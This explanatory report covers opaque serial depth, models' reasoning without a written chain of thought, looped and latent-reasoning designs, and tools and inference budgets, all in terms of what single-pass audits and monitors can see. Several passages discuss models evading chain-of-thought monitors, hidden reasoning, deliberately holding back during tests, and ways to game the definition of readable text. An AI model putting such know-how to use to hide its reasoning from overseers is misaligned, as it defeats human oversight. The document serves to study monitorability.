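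The same method gives 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the open Gemma 3 models that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse, and 11,662 for the largest, the 27B model. Both figures assume the longest text the model accepts, but doubling that length adds only 20 to the figure for the 27B model. They are upper bounds, because nobody can search all possible circuits for the shallowest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates a bound in seconds, whereas a careful calculation by hand can take hours. The program's bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28 per cent higher than the ones calculated by hand.

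*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) recalculates the bound for the smallest model as 1,954, which shows how loose these bounds are. Its version, developed at Redwood Research, lets a single gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can multiply two activations by their weights, add the results and apply ReLU. Gemma's activations have only 16 bits, so two fit into each 32-bit number and some sums need one round fewer. With these savings, each of the model's 22 layers with short-range attention has a depth of 73, each of its four layers with full attention has a depth of 79, and choosing the output token adds 32.

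For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

$$\text{depth} \approx L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

Here L is the number of layers, d the width (the length of the vector at each position) and S the number of tokens in the context. The logarithms come from adding up long lists of numbers, mostly across the width and once across the context. Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. The two logarithms are 13 and 17, so

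$$60 \times (4 \times 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 \times 86 = 5{,}160$$

Doubling the context would add 60 to the 5,160 operations, or about one per cent, whereas doubling the number of layers would double the total. Most of these operations are rounds of addition within individual matrix multiplications, so the total doesn't mean that the model can take 5,160 steps of reasoning in one pass.

The figure also holds for an answer of any length. If the model writes 10,000 tokens, the longest chain of operations from the prompt to the last token may be thousands of times longer than the figure, but it passes through readable text at every token. Written summaries, notes and messages to other agents don't raise the figure either.

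Depth has grown slowly. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on this measure, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if a closed one exceeded twice that. Among open models, depth rises with roughly the fourth root of the number of parameters active per token. They estimate from this relationship and the growth of training compute that depth would double only every three to four years if developers kept the standard design.

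Some of the depth that Sheffield and colleagues count can't support any reasoning. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a normalisation procedure many times in each layer, which adds 12,200 to its total depth. The procedure handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so it could hardly be used for hidden planning. They regard this as a flaw in their definition. Depth is more useful for detecting a design change that multiplies it by a hundred than for ranking two ordinary transformers.

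### What counts as readable

The calculation depends heavily on which points count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule that a company can apply before it trains a model. Under their rule, a point counts as readable only if pretraining taught the network to produce human-understandable material there, the set of possible outputs has not expanded since, nobody has modified the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data, and training does not send gradients back through the tokens.

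Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't break this rule, even if it garbles the chain of thought. A model can therefore have low opaque serial depth and still write text that nobody can follow. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because legibility is hard to predict before training.

They also discuss how a developer could cheat by using a natural language autoencoder to turn a model's final activations into a long block of text, turn the text back into activations and feed these into the next step. Every step would then pass through English words, but if the reconstruction were nearly perfect, the system would work just like one that passed the activations along directly. Under their rule, this system counts as opaque because training has optimised the words to encode activations, so they may no longer have their usual meaning.

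### Designs that reason without writing

In a standard transformer, an auditor who reads the text and examines every forward pass can, in principle, inspect all the computation between one readable token and the next. Some newer designs change this because they can run through the layers many times before producing a readable token.

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Running them twice doubles the depth, so the 60-layer model above would go from 5,160 to about 10,320. Greater depth can let a model compute more. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can recognise every regular language, a class of problems that includes following five cups. Looping can also help models that never trained with repeated layers. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), repeating a middle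 block of layers made some of these models perform up to twice as well on simple reasoning tasks. An auditor who had examined only the unlooped version would have underestimated what the same weights could do.

Press reports suggested that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has a looped design. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of its computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sheffield and colleagues think this could still mean two or three times the depth of the OpenAI models just before Astra. Sebastian Raschka points out that looping doesn't by itself stop a model from writing out its reasoning. A model that does more work per token may need fewer written steps, but so may a larger model without loops.

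Continuous latent reasoning allows much more serial computation between readable tokens. In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the model feeds the vector from its last layer back in as the next input, in place of a written token. Later layers can then pass information to earlier ones, which otherwise happens only through text. If the 60-layer model took 1,000 such steps, its opaque serial depth would be about 5.2 million. A looped transformer could have a similar problem if its loops shared one cache of activations, since an early loop at one token could then use the results of a late loop at the previous token. Its opaque serial depth would grow in proportion to the length of the text.

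Recurrent networks, which pass a hidden state from token to token, fall between transformers and latent reasoning in depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that each move along a path through such a network goes either up a layer or on to the next token. With 60 layers and 10,000 tokens, a path therefore has at most 10,060 moves, whereas latent reasoning over 10,000 steps could pass through 600,000 layers. Some models that look recurrent are shallower than they seem. Mamba, for instance, normally carries a hidden state from token to token, but a mathematically equivalent calculation can process all the tokens in parallel, so its depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's.

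In any of these designs, the features active during one pass through the layers are an even smaller part of the whole computation. An auditor would have to follow every loop or latent step until the model next produced a readable token, without the written steps of an ordinary chain of thought as a guide.

### Whether anyone can read the hidden steps

DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind, drafts a whole stretch of text at once and then revises it over a series of steps. It passes vectors as well as ordinary tokens from one step to the next, and its opaque serial depth depends on whether those vectors count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count them as unreadable, so the depths of the steps add up and DiffusionGemma comes out substantially deeper than an ordinary model. If the vectors were readable, its opaque serial depth would be only that of a single step. Brown-Cohen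 and colleagues treat diffusion models that pass on only text this way, because each step then starts from readable text.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing readability by checking whether someone can answer questions about a model's reasoning from the intermediate state alone. For example, researchers might insert a hint into some prompts and check whether a reader can tell from the chain of thought which prompts contained it. A harder test is to have the model try to hide something. In earlier experiments of this kind, models struggled to evade a monitor on tasks they could do well only with a chain of thought. That supports treating written reasoning as readable, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that enough training could teach a model to evade the monitor.

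There is less evidence that vectors are readable. One possible tool is the logit lens, which translates an activation into the tokens it would produce if the network stopped there. A Google DeepMind team has argued that interpretability methods can often show what DiffusionGemma's vectors encode. Sheffield and colleagues welcome this work but doubt that it can fully replace a written chain of thought, and they expect it to become less effective as models grow. Natural language autoencoders' descriptions also contain invented details, which is another reason for caution. It seems safest to treat the readability of DiffusionGemma's vectors as unsettled and to report the model's depth twice, once assuming they are readable and once assuming they aren't.

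A diffusion model's drafts may be hard to follow even when they are readable. In a written argument, each sentence builds on earlier ones, and a chain of thought often has the same order. A diffusion model may change any part of its draft at any step, so a reader could understand every word of each draft without seeing how the model got from one to the next.

### How to fit a time horizon

Depth limits what a design can do, but we can't infer from it what a trained model has learned to do. To measure that, researchers give models tasks and rate each task's difficulty by how long it takes people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the non-profit research group METR, defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

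Researchers first record how long each task takes a person and whether the model succeeds. They then fit a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where p(t) is the predicted success rate on tasks that take a person time t. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The number β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a large β, the model does nearly everything below its horizon and almost nothing above it. With a small β, it fails at some quick tasks and succeeds at some very long ones, and then h says much less about how it will do on any particular task.

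A horizon of three minutes refers to the time a person would need for the tasks, while the model usually answers within seconds. The horizon also depends on which tasks the researchers chose, so the model can't necessarily do everything a person can do in three minutes.

### Three minutes without written reasoning

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, summarises *Think Fast*, a paper they published with colleagues in June 2026. *Think Fast* extends work from December 2025 in which Ryan Greenblatt measured how well models do mathematics without a chain of thought. The team tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and questions relevant to safety. Prompts and restrictions on the output format stopped the models from writing any reasoning before they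 answered.

GPT-5.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about three minutes, though the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Across the 14 models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with an interval of 167 to 691 days. The team calculated these intervals by repeating the analysis 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of benchmarks, questions and model runs.

They also measured difficulty without involving people. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini tried each question eight times, and they recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, so it could often do without written reasoning what took o3-mini a page or two of writing. On this measure, the horizon doubled every 437 days.

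Both trends are much faster than the growth in depth. If the estimate for open models also holds for closed ones, depth roughly doubled while the no-CoT horizon doubled three times. Most of the improvement would then have come from models using their depth better, or from wider networks that do more in parallel, so a developer couldn't keep hidden reasoning constant just by keeping the number of layers constant.

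The human times are one weak point. Measured times were available for some benchmarks, and the team ran small trials for others, in which people could use a calculator, pencil and paper. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated how long a person would take, based on examples with known times. The trend stayed roughly the same when the team used only questions with measured times, and the token measure doesn't use human times. So the estimates probably don't cause the trend, though they could still shift the three-minute figure.

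Memorisation is harder to rule out. A model that has memorised an answer doesn't need to reason, however long a person would take to work it out. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test recall, but argue that enough of the others need reasoning for the overall figure to be meaningful. The doubling time also varied fairly little between subject areas, from 246 to 387 days.

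Reasoning models rarely have to answer without writing out their reasoning first. Ward and colleagues think this unfamiliar condition lowers their results, which they therefore describe as a lower bound on hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues explain why this is hard to fix. With too little elicitation, a model might not try hard, or might hold back on purpose. But if researchers train it heavily to answer without writing, it may gain abilities it didn't have before, so they would be measuring a different model.

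A few of the benchmarks require a long answer, such as a program. The model can't reason before answering, but it can build on what it has already written, so these tasks don't isolate a single pass. The short-answer results are the most relevant to a single-pass audit.

### GPT-6 Astra outgrows the tests

Ward and colleagues projected a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. GPT-6 Astra seems to have reached 25 minutes in 2026. The same team ran it on 37 of their benchmarks for *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. The table shows its percentage of correct answers without written reasoning on some of these benchmarks.

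| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64 | 89 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

The first row is especially relevant to auditors. Claude 3.5 Haiku needed two lookups to get from Dallas to Austin, while Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake. An attribution graph of one of Astra's ten-lookup answers might therefore contain ten steps that depend on one another within a single pass.

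Astra did so well that the team could no longer fit a sensible curve. It scored at least 98 per cent on ten benchmarks, and the suite has too few long tasks with short answers to show where Astra starts to fail. A fit to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of two and a half hours, with β at only 0.276. By the formula, Astra should be able to solve, without writing anything down, about a third of the tasks that take a person 32 hours, but nobody had tested this.

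To fix this, the team added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimated horizon to about 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour. When they instead removed the benchmarks on which results hardly varied, they got 9 minutes. Overall, they think the horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

Commenters on the post objected to the imaginary benchmarks. One looked at the team's data and thought Astra might well solve around half of the tasks in new benchmarks with tasks lasting two to four hours, so there was little reason to assume it would score zero on every such benchmark. On this view, Astra's horizon is not well defined, though it is probably above 8 minutes. The team replied that Astra still fails at many puzzles people solve quickly, so it would surely fail at longer puzzles of the same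 kind. The median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours, depending on how many imaginary benchmarks the team added and how long the tasks were.

The objection to the method seems right, even if 15 to 40 minutes is a reasonable guess. On the benchmarks where the team could fit a separate curve, the horizon ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for monitoring another AI's actions. A single average hides this range, so someone auditing for a particular ability would do better to look at the most similar benchmark. The 80 per cent horizon is more stable than the 50 per cent one, at 60 seconds without the imaginary benchmarks and 90 seconds with them. It is also much shorter, which means Astra is reliable only on much shorter tasks.

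A separate measurement by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, supports this. AISI has been tracking how easily monitors can oversee new models, and published its results in December as *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes. An earlier AISI estimate for Astra, cited in the summary of the imaginary benchmarks work, was 30 minutes. These figures cover only mathematics, but they make the jump more credible because they don't rely on imaginary benchmarks.

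If Astra is at most two or three times as deep as its predecessors, depth alone can't easily explain why its horizon is five to thirteen times that of GPT-5.5. Calculated depth may rule out some kinds of hidden reasoning, but it poorly predicts how much hidden reasoning a model does.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Some models can do more in a single pass if the prompt contains extra tokens with no useful content. Greenblatt found gains both from such filler and from repeating the question. In tests of Astra, the filler was the numbers from 1 to N, placed after the question. On competition mathematics, where Astra scored 77.1 per cent without filler, accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points with 10 numbers, 6.5 with 50, 9.5 with 100 and 12.4 with 500. With 1,000 numbers the gain was 11.6 points, so the benefit seems to level off. The testers confirmed that none of the 71,000 answers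 involved hidden reasoning tokens.

Filler gives the network more positions to compute at in parallel, but it barely changes the longest chain of operations. Repeating the question probably helps for a related reason. The model can't attend to later tokens, so it processes the start of the first copy without access to the end. When it processes the second copy, it can use the whole question from the first word.

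Filler doesn't help on every task. Gains on graduate-level science questions were at most 3.7 points, and Astra's accuracy on a set of numerical questions about scheming fell by 14.2 points with 10 numbers and by 7.5 with 1,000. The experiments with shuffles also showed that filler can't replace steps that have to come one after another.

Filler still complicates audits that make claims only about single passes. An auditor who examines Astra's activations on the question without filler may find no sign of a solution that the model would reach in one pass with 500 filler tokens. With filler in the prompt, the relevant features could be active at any of those 500 positions, so an auditor who reads only the last one could miss them.

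### Beside agents that write and use tools

METR measures horizons for agents, which write out their reasoning, run code and correct their mistakes over many passes. On its set of more than a hundred software tasks, these horizons now reach many hours, compared with three minutes for GPT-5.5 without written reasoning. METR's original analysis found that the agents' horizon doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast as the no-CoT horizon. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports METR's more recent estimate, a doubling time of roughly 4.2 months since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared.

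Ward and colleagues found that the two trends diverged after GPT-4, and they attribute most of the gains since then to written reasoning. If so, single-pass audits were covering a shrinking share of what models could do, at least until Astra. Astra's jump narrows the gap for short questions but doesn't close it. Even the top of the team's range, an hour, is much shorter than the tasks that agents complete.

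The two sets of tasks are too different for the ratio of their horizons (ten hours to three minutes, or 200) to measure how much a single-pass audit misses. METR's tasks are software projects that experts completed, whereas *Think Fast* consists mostly of short questions, and a model estimated the human times for many of them. An hour of programming may include plenty of routine typing and waiting for tests to run, while an hour on one mathematics problem may be nearly all reasoning.

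The agents also have tools, so the ratio would combine the effects of tools and chain of thought. Many of METR's tasks require changing files and running programs, which a model can't do without tools however well it reasons. The interval for GPT-5.5's no-CoT horizon is also wide, running from 50 seconds to 62 minutes, so ten hours could be anywhere from about 10 to about 700 times as long.

To get a meaningful ratio, researchers would have to run the same model on the same tasks with the same tools, both with and without written reasoning. Comments on *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggest that METR run a no-CoT test on its existing tasks and that researchers publish the ratio as an index. But one comment also describes METR's tasks as basically saturated. If so, the horizon with written reasoning would be as hard to estimate as Astra's is without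 it.

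## How tools, memory and repeated calls add computation outside the model

A chain of thought lets a model take more steps, but the model still has to perform each one. An agent can pass some steps to ordinary software, which adds numbers, searches documents or runs tests without using the model's weights. Interpretability tools can't show this computation, even if an auditor examines every forward pass.

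### One task, step by step

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, define an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness, their word for the scaffold. The scaffold calls the model in a loop, and we can write one turn of it as

$$a_t \sim M(c_t), \qquad (o_t, e_{t+1}) = E(a_t, e_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = S(c_t, a_t, o_t)$$

The model M takes the context $c_t$ and writes $a_t$, which may include reasoning and a tool call. The environment E is the programs, files and websites the agent can reach. It carries out the call and returns a result $o_t$, and its state may change from $e_t$ to $e_{t+1}$. The scaffold S then builds the next context, $c_{t+1}$. Only M uses the weights, and writing a single $a_t$ can take thousands of forward passes.

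Suppose a user asks an agent for the total of last year's 12,000 invoices, which are in a file. The scaffold uses simple text handling to combine the question, instructions and a description of each tool into a prompt. The model processes this prompt and writes a short command to open the file and add up the amounts. All the computation in the model's step happens in the weights, including the choice of tool and the wording of the command.

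Tool calls have a fixed format, so the scaffold can recognise the command and pass it to a program. The program opens the file and adds the numbers in it. The model isn't running while the program works, whether that takes a millisecond or a week.

Suppose the program stops with an error because some amounts contain a currency sign. The scaffold adds the error message to the context and calls the model again. In new forward passes, the model processes the message and writes a second command that removes the signs first. This time the program returns a total, which the scaffold adds to the context and the model copies into a sentence for the user. The scaffold then ends the loop because this output contains no tool call.

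The tool added up the invoices, not the model, so an auditor who could read every forward pass perfectly would find the question, the two commands, the error and eventually the total, but not the addition.

### Calculation, information, storage and feedback

In the invoice example, the program mainly contributed a calculation. An auditor may be able to tell from the model's activations just before such a call that a tool is needed. Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes to predict this in *Beyond the Black Box*. But those activations can't contain the call's result, and they reveal little about what the program can do. The pass that writes "run this file" could look the same whether the file adds up invoices or simulates the weather.

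Search and retrieval supply information about events after a model's training, which its weights lack, and about the many older facts that the weights store unreliably. If someone published a software flaw yesterday, an auditor who examines the model without a search tool will find no feature for that flaw. Once an agent finds the announcement, the text enters the context and can activate features for its content. An auditor can see this only by running the model on the same documents, and no one can list in advance every document an agent might find.

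Files and notes add storage. Van Duijn and colleagues describe language models as memory-less functions, since a model retains nothing from one call to the next unless the scaffold supplies it again. The context also has a maximum length, so a long project may not fit. An agent can get around this by writing notes to a file. On Monday, for example, it might spend hours learning that a server rejects requests above a certain size, then record this in one line. On Thursday it starts with an empty context, reads the line and avoids the problem. An auditor who examines a forward pass from Thursday may find a feature for the size limit, but not the hours of work behind it. If the pass came before the agent opened the file, even that feature will be missing. The notes improve the system without changing the weights, so auditing the weights again would reveal no improvement.

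Tests and error messages give a model feedback, which differs from other information because it depends on what the model has just done. A model's first draft of code often contains mistakes, but the model may be able to correct them once the agent runs the code and gets an error message pointing to the faulty line. An auditor who examines only the passes that produced that line might conclude that the model doesn't understand the problem. To find out whether the model can correct the mistake, the auditor would also need the error message and the passes that follow it.

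Feedback also makes repeated calls more valuable. If a model has a one in ten chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has an 88 per cent chance of solving it at least once in twenty attempts. The extra attempts help only if something can identify a successful one, which an automatic test can do without using the model. The successful attempt may differ from the failures by only a few randomly sampled tokens, and an auditor who reads one attempt at random will probably see a failure.

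An agent doesn't always use the feedback available to it. In *quadratic sieve*, Lawrence describes using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help write a program that factors numbers. Codex was very good at reading and writing code, but it tended not to run experiments and gather data until Lawrence asked for measurements, even though Lawrence had already said that performance mattered.

### Multiplying two 20-digit numbers

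To see how much work each arrangement leaves to the model, suppose the task is to multiply 48,213,907,556,120,394,871 by 73,095,618,240,977,563,102.

If a model has to multiply two 20-digit numbers and answer at once, it can't write down intermediate results. The method taught in schools multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, which gives 400 small products, and then adds them in columns. Because multiplication is in TC⁰, a large enough network with a fixed number of layers could do this in parallel, but training would have to produce that network.

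Some digits of the answer are much easier than others. Multiplying 48.2 by 73.1 gives about 3,523, which is enough to get the first three digits right. The last digit is simply 1 × 2. The twentieth digit from the right, however, depends on 20 of the small products and on whatever carries over from the 19 columns before it. An auditor might find features for the rough size of the answer and for its last digit, and nothing for the digits in between. (Even a direct answer takes more than one forward pass, because 40 digits don't fit into one token, but the model writes no working.)

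With a chain of thought, the model can do long multiplication as a person would on paper. It writes up to 20 rows of up to 21 digits and then adds the rows one at a time, which comes to about 1,000 digits of working. Each step is easy, such as multiplying two digits and adding a carry. The difficulty is that one wrong digit can spoil the answer. If the model gets each digit right 99.9 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, its chance of getting all of them right is

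$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

At 99.99 per cent accuracy per digit, the chance of getting all thousand digits right rises to about 90 per cent. An auditor who examined one of these passes would find a single small step, and would need other evidence to estimate how reliably the model can complete a thousand in a row.

With a code tool, the model needs to write only one line:

`print(48213907556120394871 * 73095618240977563102)`

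Python handles whole numbers of any length exactly, so the program returns 3524225380627959895998772339335559649842. The model has to recognise that the task is a multiplication, copy 40 digits into the command and copy 40 digits out of the result. Copying is much easier to do reliably than long multiplication. If the model copied each digit with 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would get all 80 right about 92 per cent of the time.

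The model's activations don't contain the product until the program returns it. An attribution graph of the passes that write the answer would probably trace each digit back to the same digit in the tool result. The model is only copying in those passes, but an auditor who concluded that it can't produce the answer would be wrong, as with the cosine of a large number.

### The factoring of RSA-896

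A much larger calculation in September 2026 divided the work in a similar way. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. The RSA Factoring Challenges, which began in 1991, published such products for anyone to factor, to encourage research on this problem. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring one of them with Claude on 19 September and gives both factors. The number has 896 bits, or 270 decimal digits, and each factor has 135 digits. Anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors in Python.

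The method and most of the software were much older than Claude's contribution. CADO-NFS is a free program from a team at INRIA Nancy, a French research institute. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), researchers had already used it to factor an 829-bit number. The computation used tens of thousands of machines and would have taken 2,700 years on a single processor core. CADO-NFS implements the general number field sieve, the standard algorithm for numbers of this size.

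*Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), which summarises Weis's account, gives the fullest description of who did what. Claude adapted CADO-NFS to run on GPUs, the chips that also train and run AI models. It then managed the calculation as low-priority jobs that used up to 2,048 GPUs when they were otherwise idle. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes Weis as an Anthropic researcher, and the GPUs belonged to the company's own computing fleet. The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, an average of about 1,100 GPUs at a time. Claude did not make the underlying algorithm meaningfully faster.

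People had designed the algorithm and written the original program, and Weis chose the target. Claude did the software engineering and kept the jobs running, and the GPUs did the arithmetic that produced the factors. It is unclear from the summary how much guidance Claude needed from Weis, which matters for judging how independently Claude worked.

Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports on a similar project earlier that month, in which Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit challenge number, also with CADO-NFS on GPUs. Choosing suitable polynomials took 643 GPU-days. Sieving, the search for numerical relations that together reveal the factors, took 3,813 GPU-days, and the linear algebra that combines the relations took 467. Cognition's Devin coding agents helped write and optimise the GPU code, tune its settings and organise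 the runs. Lu estimates that the practical cost of sieving fell about tenfold compared with the best publicly known methods.

technews suggests that Claude mostly provided "glue", doing the tedious work of moving existing software to new hardware instead of discovering any mathematics. That seems fair as a description, but it would be a mistake to treat the work as unimportant. The software had been free for years, and a tenfold reduction in cost, as in Lu's project, can decide whether anyone attempts a calculation at all.

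An auditor who read every forward pass in which Claude worked on the code might have found features for GPU memory, number theory and job scheduling. Those features would be good evidence that Claude could do this kind of engineering, but the auditor would not have found the factors, because nothing had computed them until the GPUs finished.

### Model capability and system capability

One might object that Claude didn't factor RSA-896 itself, just as a person using a calculator doesn't multiply 20-digit numbers in their head. On this view, factoring was a capability of the whole system, so an audit that didn't find it in the model wasn't wrong. One could add that if tools count, any model that can write a command can do whatever any program can do, and "capability" no longer describes anything about the model.

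People use the word "capability" in two ways. In the narrow usage, a model's capability is what its weights can do with a prompt and the text the model writes for itself. We need this usage to measure hidden reasoning and to ask how well a model would work if its tools failed. The objection is right in this sense. Claude clearly couldn't have factored RSA-896 by reasoning in text. Sieving for Lu's smaller number produced about 13.85 billion relations, so a model would need 13.85 billion tokens to write them down, even at one token per relation.

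System capability is what someone could do with the model, given a particular scaffold, set of tools and budget. This is usually what matters when deciding whether to release the model, and to anyone who still relies on a 1,024-bit RSA key. According to technews, Weis concludes that such keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre-sized GPU fleets, though the much stronger 2,048-bit keys now in use are unaffected. The arithmetic happened outside Claude's weights, but that does not make 1,024-bit keys any safer.

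Models differ in what they can do with the same tools. Almost any current model can write the line of Python that multiplies two numbers, but far fewer could adapt a large number-theory program to run on GPUs and then manage ten days of jobs on a shared fleet. To measure how much the model contributes, researchers can keep the tools and budget fixed while they change the model, or give the same machines to human experts working without a model. The factoring of RSA-896 was a single project with no such comparison, so it is hard to say how much longer Weis would have taken without Claude.

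A claim about system capability must also specify the task carefully. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) links to the page where Weis published the factors, and an agent with a search tool could now find that page and copy them. It would give the right answer within seconds even if it could not factor any other number of that size. A fair test would need a new number and a list of the software and hardware the agent may use.

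Claude can't factor an 896-bit number by itself, but the system that Weis put together can. A single-pass audit can provide evidence about what the model can't do alone, but the system's limits also depend on software and hardware that the auditor never examined. A new program or more GPUs can let the system do something it couldn't do before, even if the weights never change.

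## How scaffolds and inference budgets change measured capability

An inference budget, set by whoever runs the agent, caps the tokens or computing power a model can use on a task. When the budget runs out, the scaffold stops the run and the evaluator usually records a failure. The same model with the same tools can therefore score very differently at one million tokens and at ten million, so its capability is best described by a curve that shows how success rises with the budget.

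McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, drew such curves at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They calculate the score at a budget of b tokens as

$$S(b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \, \mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le b)$$

where N is the number of attempts, $s_i$ is the score attempt i eventually gets (on most benchmarks, 1 if it solves the task and 0 if not) and $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens it had used when it got there. The last factor is 1 if the attempt got there within the budget and 0 if it didn't. One set of long runs therefore gives the score at every smaller budget too. If the curve is still rising where it ends, the final score is only a lower bound. OpenAI has begun to publish curves as well, and its GPT-5.6 system card shows performance at several levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score.

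A budget of 50 million tokens allows much less than 50 million tokens of new reasoning, because AISI's budgets count input as well as output, and an agent rereads much of its earlier work at every call. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, ran one coding agent until it had used 100 million tokens, and in one session only about 3 million of these were new to the system.

### One long attempt or many short ones

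A user can spend a budget serially, on one long attempt in which the agent explores and corrects its mistakes, or in parallel, on several shorter attempts of which only the best counts. Let p(b) be the chance that one attempt solves a particular task within b tokens. If the user splits a total budget B equally among k independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k(B) = 1 - \left(1 - p(B/k)\right)^k$$

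Suppose the budget is 30 million tokens. One task needs at least 20 million tokens of sequential work. A single long attempt solves it half the time, but fifteen attempts of 2 million tokens each will never solve it. On another task, an attempt of 2 million tokens has a 10 per cent chance of success, and longer attempts do no better because the model sticks with its first idea. Splitting the budget into fifteen independent short attempts raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 79 per cent.

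Without a test to identify the correct attempt, an agent has to choose among its attempts itself, and *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents doing this consistently scored below pass@k.

### AISI's tests at larger budgets

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published a test of whether the usual budgets were too small for cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes runs in which models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The scaffold used compaction, which summarises earlier work so that a long run fits into the context. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The version of the suite that McFadyen and colleagues use has 71 tasks, so 8 per cent would be about six tasks.

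Success rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the token budget. In AISI's example, a model goes from 5 per cent at 2 million tokens to 30 per cent at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. Each doubling adds as many tokens as the whole previous budget, but the runs were still inexpensive. At the 50-million limit, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. An attacker could easily afford that, so a tighter cap in an evaluation mainly saves the evaluator money and doesn't reflect a limit on misuse.

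McFadyen and colleagues then extended the work beyond cyber tasks. They tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. All models used the same simple ReAct-style scaffold, in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without, and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

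The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, from raising the budget above the level typical of published evaluations. The last two columns give success rates for one attempt using the whole budget and for ten attempts sharing it. HealthBench gives partial credit, so the researchers counted scores above the median as successes where they needed a yes-or-no result.

| Benchmark | Budget increase (tokens) | Gain | One attempt | Ten attempts |
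|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (work in a command line) | 7.3M → 10M | 1.3 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M → 30M | 0.3 | 67.3 | 70.1 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1M → 10M | 11.7 | 62.5 | 65.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64K → 5M | 11.9 | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16K → 10M | 0.3 | 50.1 | 78.4 |

The first two rows seem to conflict with AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which reports a gain of about 25 per cent on the same two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Published budgets range from about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and from about 0.5 million to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. How much capability an evaluator misses depends on the budget used, from a great deal at the bottom of these ranges to almost nothing at the top.

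### Longer tasks need larger budgets

AISI also looked for the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. This minimum grew with the time t a skilled person would take, roughly as

$$\text{tokens} \approx c \, t^{\alpha}, \qquad 0.7 \le \alpha \le 1.0$$

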